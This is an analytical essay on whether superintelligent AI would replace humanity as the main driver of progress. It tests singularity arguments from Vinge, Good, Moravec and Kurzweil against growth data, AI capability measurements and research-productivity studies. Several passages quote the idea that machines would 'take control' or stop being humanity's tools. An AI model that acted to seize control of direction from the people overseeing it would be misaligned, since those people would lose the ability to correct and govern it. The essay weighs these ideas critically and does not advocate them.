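# Would superintelligent AI replace humanity as the main driver of civilisational progress?

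## What does the argument claim, and who has made it?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change so fast that earlier models of human affairs stop applying. Writers on the subject often also claim that AI systems far more intelligent than people will replace humanity as the main driver of civilisation's progress, meaning the growth of science, technology and what people can do with them. One argument for this claim is that evolution takes many thousands of years to alter human bodies and brains, while technology can alter a trade or a science within one career. On this argument, people will at some point be unable to make further progress, and superintelligent machines will make it instead.

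### The argument and its missing premises

In order, the steps are these:

1. Technology comes to change faster than human biology can follow.
2. People therefore cannot keep progress going by themselves.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore takes over from people as the main driver of progress.

Both uses of "therefore" need help. Someone could accept that technology outruns biology and still deny that people are finished as inventors. Someone could also accept that people need assistance and deny that the assistant takes over. Three further assumptions fill the gaps, and those who make the argument usually leave them unspoken:

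- (a) People will not enhance themselves fast enough to close the gap.
- (b) AI will replace human effort in research, where it might have complemented it.
- (c) No task that progress depends on will stay with people.

Without assumption (a), we can conclude little from a gap between technology and inherited biology, since people might alter their biology or connect themselves more closely to the technology. Assumption (b) concerns whether a machine complements a worker or replaces them. A spreadsheet helps an accountant get through more accounts, whereas a ticket machine replaces the clerk. A very good AI system could either complement or replace a scientist. Assumption (c) rules out what economists call a weak link, a task so necessary that poor output there limits the whole, however good the other tasks become. For example, even if a machine can design the molecule for a new medicine in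 an afternoon, the medicine will take at least two years to reach pharmacies if it still needs two years of trials in human patients.

The argument also assumes that engineers can build a superintelligence, though most of its proponents state this assumption openly. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest, a definition close to the wording in Brundage's (2015) review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A program that beats every chemist at chemistry but cannot plan a budget does not meet this standard.

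In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind of human quality running at very high speed, and "strong superhumanity" is a mind better in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years of dog life, would reach any human insight. The distinction matters for research because a merely fast mind could do sooner what people would have done anyway, while a mind better in kind might make discoveries that people could not make at any speed.

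An intelligence explosion is a process in which machines design better machines, which in turn design even better ones. It is one way a superintelligence might come about. The singularity is the effect on human affairs. People often use the three terms interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion.

"Main driver" is looser than any of them. It can mean whoever does most of the work of discovery, whoever limits its pace, or whoever decides its direction, and these are often different people. In a university research group, for example, the professor may choose which disease to study and when to drop a line of work, while six junior researchers do nearly all the experiments and write most of the papers. If the work depends on a microscope that only one technician can run, at two samples a day, the technician limits the group's pace. The professor, the junior researchers and the technician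 could each be called the main driver of the group's progress.

Now suppose the university hands the work of the six junior researchers to an AI system. The AI then does most of the work of discovery, but the professor still sets the aims and the technician still sets the pace, which may hardly rise. A newspaper that reported "AI now drives this group's research" would be right only in the sense that AI does most of the work.

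The unspoken assumptions divide along the same lines. Whether AI replaces or complements human effort mostly affects who does the work, and whether some essential task stays human mostly affects the pace. None of the listed assumptions affects direction, because a machine could do all the work, at its own speed, on aims that people had given it. Concluding that AI would also set the direction requires a further premise about control, which the biological starting point does not supply.

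### Who has said what

The word "singularity" enters this history through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) memorial essay for his friend the mathematician, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers tend to quote that sentence alone. Just before it, Ulam reports that von Neumann feared civilisation might come to value abstract science less, and that human curiosity might move on to entirely different things. Such a loss of interest would be a different way for progress to stop. Neither superhuman machines nor biology appears in the passage, and even Vinge, who adopted the word, thought von Neumann had normal progress in mind.

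In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing argued that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangers from AI, lists the passage as a description of how machine intelligence might quickly lead to machine takeover. Turing's claim about control concerns direction, the sense of "main driver" that the biological argument does not address.

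The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

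Good's word "need" implies that the machine would make further human invention unnecessary, not impossible, and his argument does not rely on evolution being slow. He did hold that human survival depends on building such a machine early, which sounds more like a claim that people cannot manage alone, but that claim is about survival, not progress. As Vinge quotes him, the machine is the last invention people need make "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. If that condition holds, machines do the work and set the pace, and people may still choose the direction. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

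Vinge combined the acceleration Ulam described with the machine Good described. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that shortly after its arrival "the human era will be ended". He supports this mainly by comparing it to the rise of humans over other animals. Animals adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can model the world in their heads and consider what would happen if something changed. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would take us into a regime as different from the human past as we are from the lower animals.

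This comparison gives some support to the case for a change of pace, because trying things out in a model is quicker than trying them out in the world. But that helps only where the model is good enough to stand in for the world, and the comparison rests on a single precedent. Vinge conceded that he had only analogies for what would follow the singularity. On the direction of progress, he made a second comparison with animals, writing that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. In the magazine version of the essay, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the whole event as the passing of humankind "from center stage".

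Vinge came nearest to claiming that people cannot sustain progress unaided when he described how the singularity might fail to happen. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had thought that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than scientists generally believe, in which case the machines of the day might have been ten billion times too weak. If the minority was right, or if the philosophical arguments against machine minds were sound, Vinge expected improvement in computer hardware to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work that further improvement required. The world would have some very powerful computers, and the period would look like a golden age, but it would also be an end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

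This is a conditional claim about one industry, and Vinge offered no data for it. It also conflates superhuman AI with software that does part of an engineer's job without being anything like a mind. Vinge himself mentioned that computer-aided design tools were already relieving people of low-level drudgery. If such tools kept improving, engineers might manage without superhuman AI for a long time.

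Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the claim about biology most clearly. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 1* (1998), an online preview of one of his books, he compares a village and a stone axe with Manhattan and a microprocessor. He argues that people adapted biologically to circumstances like the village over more than a million years, while the circumstances of Manhattan evolved culturally, "much too fast for our biology to have kept up".

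Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years. He wrote that culture still depended utterly on biological humans, but that machines played a greater part each year in maintaining it and making it grow. Eventually, machines would maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture would then pass from one generation of machines to the next, and evolve independently of human biology and its limitations. He called this a genetic takeover.

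Moravec describes both the speed gap and the takeover, but the link between them is less clear. In his account, machines take over because they become competent, which could happen whether or not people had reached their limits. He also did not treat replacement as the only remedy for the gap. In a 1995 statement in Elon University's collection of predictions, he proposed that people catch up with technology by speeding up their own evolution. They could change themselves and also build "robot children" suited to the new conditions.

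None of these writers lays out all three steps as a single argument in their best-known statements, so the full argument seems to be a composite. An entry on postbiological evolution in the online reference work Encyclopedia.pub comes closest to stating it whole: cultural evolution is much faster than biological evolution, so human biology and the capability of human brains become the limiting factor, and AI is the most probable solution. Even there the takeover is incomplete, because AI at that stage is a tool people use to solve scientific problems faster and more accurately than their own minds can. People would still choose the problems, even if AI did most of the work.

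Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, makes a recent version of the argument that doesn't depend on the race against biology. Erden associates the singularity mainly with AI that advances science and technology autonomously, and argues that ordinary human limits put people at a disadvantage. Nobody can take in more than a fraction of what humanity knows. Some problems have too many dimensions for people to represent with conventional methods. Every new expert has to start training from scratch, and the training keeps getting longer, while a machine could keep what it had learned. These limits would matter even if technology changed slowly, so they are a stronger reason than that race to doubt that people can keep driving progress alone. But people could still make discoveries despite these disadvantages. Erden also thought the machine learning of early 2025 was unfit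 to drive progress autonomously, mainly because it lost old knowledge when it learned something new, and predicted that AI would do so only if it were designed differently.

### Two futures under one name

Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might "wake up", large networks might wake up together with their users, people might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Only the first is AI in the usual sense. The other three belong, wholly or partly, to intelligence amplification, which means using tools, interfaces or biology to increase what people can do, rather than building a separate AI.

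"Singularity" therefore names two different futures, one in which artificial superintelligence appears beside humanity and one in which people themselves become more than human. The replacement argument depends on the first. Although Vinge wrote about the end of the human era, he said the second was the best outcome he could ask for, with humans becoming "their own successors".

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil forecasts that outcome. In *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, a review of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Sarosiek (2025) reports that he expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and the singularity to follow by 2045, based on a law that each advance makes the next one easier. Kurzweil fully accepts the speed of technology but rejects assumption (a), because he expects the human mind to merge with machines and gain their memory and precision, leaving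 no separate party to replace humanity. Sarosiek thinks the dates reflect metaphysical conviction more than empirical projection, and points out that joining brains to cloud computing would require breakthroughs in neuroscience that remain speculative.

Even if the breakthroughs come, it is unclear how far merging would preserve humanity's role. If a merged person does nearly all of their thinking in the computer, then machines still do most of the work of discovery, and the human part perhaps contributes the aims. And if only a few people can afford to merge, which Sarosiek thinks likely, then a small part of humanity would hold the role that humanity as a whole once had.

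### What follows from what

The speed gap does not imply replacement. Moravec's own pictures are the best evidence. Between the stone axe and the microprocessor, technology changed beyond recognition while human biology changed very little by comparison, yet people did the inventing and were the main driver of progress in every sense. They managed this through culture, by writing things down, building schools and instruments, and dividing up the labour. To conclude from the gap that people cannot go on, one has to show that there is a point past which human brains make no further headway, however well schooled and equipped. We cannot tell from the size of the gap where that point is, or whether we are anywhere near it.

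Even if there is a ceiling on what people can achieve, it does not follow that AI would replace them, because progress might stop there. This is what happens in Vinge's golden age, where people can go no further and no machine can take over. The argument also needs the premise that someone can build such a machine, and human limits are not evidence for that.

Replacement does not require the ceiling either. Farmers replaced plough horses with tractors because tractors did the job faster and more cheaply, even though horses could still plough. AI could likewise take over most of the work of discovery while human scientists were still capable of doing it. So a critic who shows that human science is healthy has answered step 2 but has not refuted the conclusion. Evidence that human research is slowing down would show that it needs help, but not whether AI can provide it.

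Replacement also does not require an intelligence explosion. Vinge expected the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution, but he listed a gradual trend among its early symptoms, in which automation reaches higher and higher-level jobs and leaves the truly productive work to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". The takeover Moravec describes also proceeds year by year for most of its course. If either trend continued far enough, people would do little of the discovering, even if no machine ever set off a runaway cycle of redesign. Even good objections to an intelligence explosion therefore concern how fast replacement might come and do not rule it out.

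An intelligence explosion would not settle who decides what the machines work on. Good allowed that the machine might be docile, but Vinge thought this as absurd as a human serving rabbits. Erden observes that many analyses treat people as passive observers once AI can improve itself, and disputes the assumption behind them. If engineers built AI from structured parts that people could read and modify, human guidance of the process would be "more of a choice rather than an inevitability". Erden could cite only early demonstrations of this way of building AI. Whether or not it works, it is logically possible for machines to do nearly all the discovering while people decide what is worth discovering.

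## Does technology change faster than human biology can follow?

The first step of the argument compares the speeds of technological change and human biology, which have no common unit. Engineers measure technology in transistors, economists in income and historians in inventions, while biologists count generations and neuroscientists count nerve impulses. "Follow" is also vague, because people could fall behind in producing technology, understanding it or adapting their lives to it, and evidence about one of these may not apply to the others.

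Technology does change faster than human biology if biology means only genes. A human generation lasts about 25 to 30 years, and natural selection needs many of them. The ability to digest milk in adulthood, one of the fastest genetic changes known in humans, took several thousand years to become common in northern Europe. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) counted slightly more than 32 doublings in computer performance since the Second World War, a gain of about four-billionfold in sixty years. But people kept inventing during that time, so the argument that AI would replace them as the main driver of progress holds only if technology changes too fast for them to keep up even with their schooling, tools and institutions.

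### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argues that technology advances at an increasing pace because of two feedback loops. First, each generation of tools helps to make the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design new ones. Second, as a technology becomes cheaper and more useful, it attracts more money and people, which speeds up its improvement. Kurzweil also argues that when one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. In computing, he counts integrated circuits as the fifth method, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors.

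Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles about every ten years. If the rate in 2000 is one year of progress per year, then *t* years later it is 2^(*t*/10), and the total for the century is about 14,800 years of progress at the 2000 rate. Kurzweil's figure is 20,000, because he thinks the doubling time is itself getting shorter. By the same reckoning, the whole twentieth century achieved only 25 years of progress.

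The evidence that technological change is accelerating is strongest for computing. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers by speed per thousand dollars and found that the doubling time fell from three years (1910 to 1950) to two years (1950 to 1966) and then to about one year. The evidence for technology in general is much weaker because there is no agreed measure of progress. Airliners, for example, cruise at about the same speed as in the 1960s but are safer and cheaper to run, so the doubling time depends on how much weight we give each improvement. Kurzweil also predicted that a century of progress, at the rate of 2001, would take only 25 calendar years. That period has now passed, but we cannot say whether he was right without an agreed unit of progress.

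Similar extrapolations have failed before. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the idea to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini also object that Kurzweil treats a pattern in computer hardware as the purpose of the universe, from the Big Bang to the singularity. This objection counts against his claim that the singularity is inevitable, but not against the hardware trend, which doesn't depend on the universe having a purpose.

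### Counting milestones

Kurzweil extended the law beyond computing by using lists of milestones, such as the first cities, the printing press and the transistor, which become more frequent towards the present. The data in one of his central graphs came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who thinks Kurzweil drew the wrong conclusion from them.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) describes how he collected 302 events from fifteen timelines and grouped them into 28 clusters, or milestones. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. The change at each milestone is therefore a constant divided by the gap that follows it. If the change roughly doubles from one milestone to the next, each gap is about half the one before. Gaps of 6 years, 3 years, 18 months and so on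 never add up to more than 12 years, so this trend reaches infinite change on a definite date. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* credits Kurzweil as one of the first to arrange evolutionary history along this kind of hyperbolic curve.

Modis thinks that an S-curve fits the same points. In an S-curve, or logistic curve, growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room that remains:

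X(*t*) = M / (1 + e^(−a(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, *t*₀ the midpoint and *a* the steepness. Far below the ceiling, the S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. On Modis's figures, the two curves differ by 15 per cent only once the S-curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, so we cannot tell from early data which curve a process is following. But the two curves give different forecasts. When fitted to the milestones, the exponential trend put the next three in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with infinite change soon after 2022, while the S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078.

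In a later update, Modis's *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* noted that the milestones the exponential trend required by 2018 had not appeared. Modis (2024) kept the S-curve's milestone dates of 2033 and 2078. But *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) uses a new list that counts AI as a milestone, dated to 2023, and expects the next around 2050. By his own dating, the AI milestone arrived 14 years later than the exponential fit had predicted and 10 years earlier than the S-curve had.

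Modis now thinks the rate of change may be near its peak, but the gaps between milestones on his new list are still shrinking, from 46 years between nuclear energy and the Internet to 28 between the Internet and AI. His method also cannot measure how much change AI brings until the next milestone arrives, so the peak depends on a point he extrapolated from the earlier ones.

The data have worse problems. One of the original timelines came without dates, so Modis supplied them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and some entries came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. The date for the domestication of fire moved from 325,000 years ago in the old list to 700,000 years ago in the new one. Modis calls the choice of milestones subjective, and in the 2012 chapter he wonders whether there is any acceleration at all. People remember more of what happened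 recently, and someone had just told him he should have included Facebook. If the milestones cluster near the present mostly because of memory, they support neither Kurzweil nor Modis.

The remaining argument, the general one from S-curves, doesn't depend on milestones. Kurzweil accepts that each single technology levels off, but he expects what Fisher and Severini call a "cascade of S-curves", in which a steeper curve always takes over. Modis replies that the cascade itself has a ceiling. He is surely right that no physical quantity can grow forever, but a ceiling matters to the argument only if we know roughly where it is, and his attempts to locate ceilings have had mixed results. He expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent of the population within ten years, and to grow further only after a lull. No lull came, and by 2023 about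 two thirds of all people were online, according to the International Telecommunication Union.

### Growth over thousands of years

Economists have tried to do without milestones by using population and output. In a 1993 paper, *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Michael Kremer proposed a simple loop: more people have more ideas, and better ideas let the same land feed more people. In the simplest version, the growth rate of the population is proportional to its size, P:

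dP/d*t* = *k*P², and so P = 1 / (*k*(T − *t*))

This is again a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at date T. It rises faster than any exponential, because each doubling of the population takes half as long as the one before. Kremer found that it fitted estimates of world population over most of history. As further evidence, he cited regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the regions that had started with more people generally had better technology. Eurasia was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

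David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied a related model with random shocks to estimates of world output over twelve thousand years. The median date at which the fitted model reached infinity was 2047. Output cannot be infinite, and Roodman took the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable rather than as a forecast. He took it to mean that we should not simply assume the steady growth of recent decades will continue.

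Nobody counted the world's people or its output for most of the period both studies cover. Historians reconstructed the ancient figures, often from very little evidence, so a good fit to them is less impressive than it looks. The loop between population and technology has also broken. *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity* notes that world population left its hyperbolic path in the mid-1960s. As people became richer, they had fewer children, so better technology no longer led to more inventors at the old rate.

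Income data for rich countries are much better, and they don't show acceleration. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones reports that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for nearly 150 years. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all spread during this period, but none of them permanently raised the growth rate. Income is an imperfect measure of technology because it mostly leaves out free products, such as some software. If research productivity is falling, even steady growth may have required more and more researchers. Still, if the pace of all technological change had doubled every ten years, the effect should have appeared in these figures. Technology changes quickly, but there is little evidence that its overall pace has increased since the late nineteenth century.

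### How fast AI itself improves

The argument depends on AI more than on any other technology, and AI's progress has been measured recently and fairly well. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a system completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Later measurements were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

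In METR's January table, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, requiring success in 80 per cent of attempts. By any of these estimates, AI improves much faster than a scientist can be trained. Someone who began a five-year doctorate in the month GPT-4 came out would still be working on it now, while the horizon has grown from a few minutes to more than a working day.

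This evidence has limits. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It also warns that readings above 16 hours, about the level today's best systems have reached, are unreliable because its test set has too few tasks that are long enough. The tasks mostly involve software and have clear criteria for success, and a system that fails half the time is not yet a substitute for the person who would have done them.

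Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of AI into a single Capabilities Index. The highest score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had grown about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. In September 2026 it put the rate at 14 points a year. This looks like a single acceleration followed by steady growth, whereas Kurzweil's law requires growth to keep accelerating. But a point on the index has no meaning outside it, and nobody knows how many points a doubling of scientific output would take.

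### Putting people and machines on one scale

These measurements cover only technology. To say that technology outpaces people, we need to measure both in the same unit, and the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson suggests energy. His *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) ranks everything from stars to aircraft by the energy that flows through each gram per second, which he takes as a measure of complexity. Human societies rose from about 40,000 units among hunter-gatherers to about 2 million in today's richest countries over some 300,000 years, while aircraft rose from about 1 million to 100 million within about a century.

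Machines overtake people on Chaisson's complexity scale, but the scale has little to do with discovery. A military jet ranks above every computer. A Cray-1 supercomputer from the 1970s scores 320,000 units and a modern laptop scores 280,000, although the laptop roughly matches early supercomputers in computing power. Chaisson warns that he is measuring complexity, not intelligence, and he finds no evidence in his data that the coming change is a unique event.

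Bits are a more promising unit. One bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a review in *Neuron*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that about 10 bits of information a second pass through a person performing a task.

The calculation begins with the range of things that a person might do in the next second. If each possible action *aᵢ* has probability *p(aᵢ)*, the uncertainty about what the person will do is the entropy:

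H(A) = −Σ *p(aᵢ)* log₂ *p(aᵢ)*

Eight equally likely actions, for example, give 3 bits. The difficulty is that we can make this number as large as we like by measuring more finely, since a keystroke that takes 91 milliseconds differs from one that takes 92. Zheng and Meister deal with this by looking only at people who have a definite task. A typist means to hit a particular key, and the extra millisecond makes no difference to the manuscript. They therefore subtract the variation that remains for someone who knows the task and everything that went before, which they call the context, C:

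I = H(A) − H(A|C)

For a performance without errors the subtracted part is zero, because anyone who knows the manuscript knows what the typist will do next.

A very good typist copies 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. At 5 characters a word, this is 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit on average, compared with four or five bits for a letter chosen at random from 26. Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down drastically when they have to copy random letters. The rate is therefore about 10 bits a second.

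Slow fingers do not explain the number. One champion at solving the Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second, while hardly using his hands. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, an interview with both scientists, Meister says that the rates of perception, movement and language all seem to match one another, and that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck. These are some of the rates that Zheng and Meister collected:

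| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response to a light | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving a hand quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects, over half a second | 30–50 |

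The fastest rates are about ten times the slowest, so "10 bits a second" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister think some of their individual estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and that the figure for speech is too high because it doesn't account for much of the redundancy in language.

They then compare this with what the senses take in. A light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and an eye has about 6 million of them, for a total of 1.6 billion bits a second. This is roughly 100 million times the rate of behaviour. The ratio is lower at the optic nerve, because the retina has already compressed the signal to 100 million bits a second or less, but this is still up to ten million times the typist's output.

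Zheng and Meister consider whether people take in far more than their behaviour shows. Memory champions stay close to 10 bits a second, which counts against stories of photographic memory, since people with that gift should win every contest. The feeling of seeing a whole scene in sharp detail is an illusion, because vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze. Unconscious learning is harder to rule out. Meister told Neith in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that the study covers mostly conscious activities and that the brain might in principle process much more without awareness, though he knows of no case that demonstrates it.

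### What a slow channel means for discovery

Zheng and Meister reject slow nerve cells as the explanation for the low rate. Neurons are much slower than processors. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, notes that they fire at most about 200 times a second, while processors run at 2 billion cycles a second. But a single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, already transmits about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person does. People seem to be limited by being able to follow only one train of thought at a time, and nobody knows why a brain with billions of neurons should have this limit.

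Processor speed is an equally poor guide to how fast a machine thinks. Transistors switch ten million times faster than neurons fire, but a language model that writes 50 words a second would produce only 250 bits a second by the method used for the typist, or 25 times the typist's rate. The machine's larger advantage is that its owner can run a thousand copies at once.

More seriously for the argument, the number of bits does not measure what a thought is worth. The sentence "DNA is a double helix" has 21 characters, so by the same method it carries about 21 bits, which a good typist produces in two seconds. A shopping list of the same length would carry about as much. But the sentence took years of laboratory work to establish, and biologists could do new things once they had it. The table also has no entry for proving a theorem or choosing an experiment, because these have no agreed set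 of possible actions to count. So the measurements cannot show that human thought is too limited for further discovery.

Someone who reads 35 characters a second for eight hours a day, without a break, would finish about twenty scientific papers of 50,000 characters daily, or about 7,300 a year. Scientists and engineers publish around three million papers a year, according to the US National Science Foundation. These figures give some support to Erden's point that nobody can absorb more than a fraction of what humanity knows, though most of those papers would be of no use to any given reader.

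### Producing, understanding and adapting

People have so far kept up as producers of technology, even though their brains have hardly changed. In *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016), Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich argue that this is possible because inventions come mostly from combining and improving what others have already found, often by accident, and much less from exceptional individuals. On this account, the rate of innovation depends on how many people exchange ideas, how accurately they pass them on, and how much they differ in what they try. Writing, specialisation and institutions improve all of these.

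Kremer's isolated regions fit this account, although archaeologists dispute how far a small population explains Tasmania's simpler tools. The collective brain is also limited in speed, because its members exchange ideas by talking, reading and writing, at tens of bits a second at best. But scientists do not have to send one another everything they know. A chemist can use a result from physics without repeating the experiments. The evidence that biology has made people fall behind as producers is therefore weak. They could fall behind only if something else did the producing. METR's horizons suggest that AI systems can do this for well-defined software tasks, but they do not measure human limits.

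The evidence that people cannot keep up with technology is better for understanding, at least for individuals, who can read only a small fraction of what others write. It is much less clear whether humanity as a whole could meet an idea it cannot grasp. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that can be understood. His argument is an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can run every program that another can, given enough time and memory, and he thinks minds that can create explanations are general in the same way. On his view, a superhuman machine could be faster than people or remember more, but it could not have ideas that people are unable to understand. People could also use tools to make up for being slower and remembering less, as they already do with paper.

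This directly contradicts Vinge's suggestion that a better mind might exceed ours as ours exceeds a dog's. The philosopher Colin McGinn partly agrees with Vinge, as he thinks every evolved mind, including ours, is probably unable to grasp some truths. The analogy with computers doesn't settle the matter, because being able to run every program doesn't guarantee being able to understand everything. A clerk with a rule book could carry out any program by hand and understand none of it. In Deutsch's favour, brains that evolved among hunter-gatherers have coped with quantum mechanics. But we know only of the explanations people have reached, so such successes can't show that no explanation is beyond us.

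Even if Deutsch is right, he has shown only that people could eventually understand each thing. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists with minds a thousand times faster than today's, for whom one year would be like a millennium. Human readers might be able to follow any single result and still fall further behind every day. Kurzweil takes it as obvious that unenhanced people could not keep up, and he would be right if machines ever reached that pace. But people's inability to keep up would be a result of having such machines, so it is not a reason to expect them.

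Genes cannot change fast enough to keep up with technology. Laws, habits and training can change much faster, though they often take decades. Modis gives the example of deaths from car accidents in the United States, which rose quickly until the mid-1920s, reached about 24 a year for every 100,000 people, and stayed near that level for some sixty years while the number of cars kept growing. Modis believes that society regulates itself unconsciously, but safer cars and roads seem to me a simpler explanation, and the rate has since fallen by about half. So people did adapt to the car without evolving, but the law did not require seat belts until the late 1960s, some forty years after the death rate had levelled off.

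## Could people keep progress going without AI?

If Deutsch is right, people could eventually understand anything, but new discoveries might take them longer and longer. The second step of the argument is that people cannot keep progress going by themselves. This could mean that progress without AI would stop, slow down, or only fail to speed up.

The best evidence comes from economists, who compare the growth of technology with the number of people working on it. This evidence doesn't depend on the speed of neurons or genetic change. Cold Takes' *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find* argues that ideas naturally get harder to find, so by default we should expect further stagnation in science, and that population growth is one of the likelier ways to avoid it.

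### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth obtained per unit of research effort. If 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 2 per cent a year, and it later takes 2,000 to achieve the same 2 per cent, research productivity has halved. Many economic models assume that research productivity is constant, in which case a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing exponentially forever. Bloom and colleagues tested this assumption.

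The measure of research effort is spending on research and development (R&D) divided by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. It also allows for falling talent, because if the best researchers get jobs first and later recruits earn less, the later recruits count for less.

Computer chips are their best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady growth rate of 35 per cent a year. Over the same period, the research effort of some forty chip firms and equipment makers grew 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Even the most conservative count of the relevant R&D gives a factor of 8. The version Bloom and colleagues published in 2020 repeats the finding. Vinge had feared that hardware would level off in the early 2000s without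 superhuman designers, but chip firms avoided this by hiring many more human designers.

These are the main results, with crop research counted narrowly, as work on the seeds themselves:

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Average change in productivity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | −6.8% |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | −9.9% |
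| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | −7.3% |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | −6.1% |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | −3.4% |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | −3.5% |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | −5.1% |

The size of the fall depends on what counts as relevant research. If we include work on pesticides and weedkillers, the fall for corn shrinks from 52-fold to 12-fold, and research productivity for cotton rises by 1.3 per cent a year. Research productivity in medicine also changed less steadily than the table suggests. For cancer, it rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s. Then the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial fell from more than eight to just over one by 2006. Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas in some fields may become easier to find before they become harder.

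However, progress as a whole could continue without slowing, even as individual fields run out of discoveries, if researchers keep opening new ones, as they did with electricity after steam power, and later with semiconductors and gene editing. The last row of the table matters most here because it covers the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues measure progress there by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that additional workers and machines do not explain. If new fields made up for old ones, a 23-fold rise in research effort should have greatly accelerated productivity growth. Instead, it fell somewhat.

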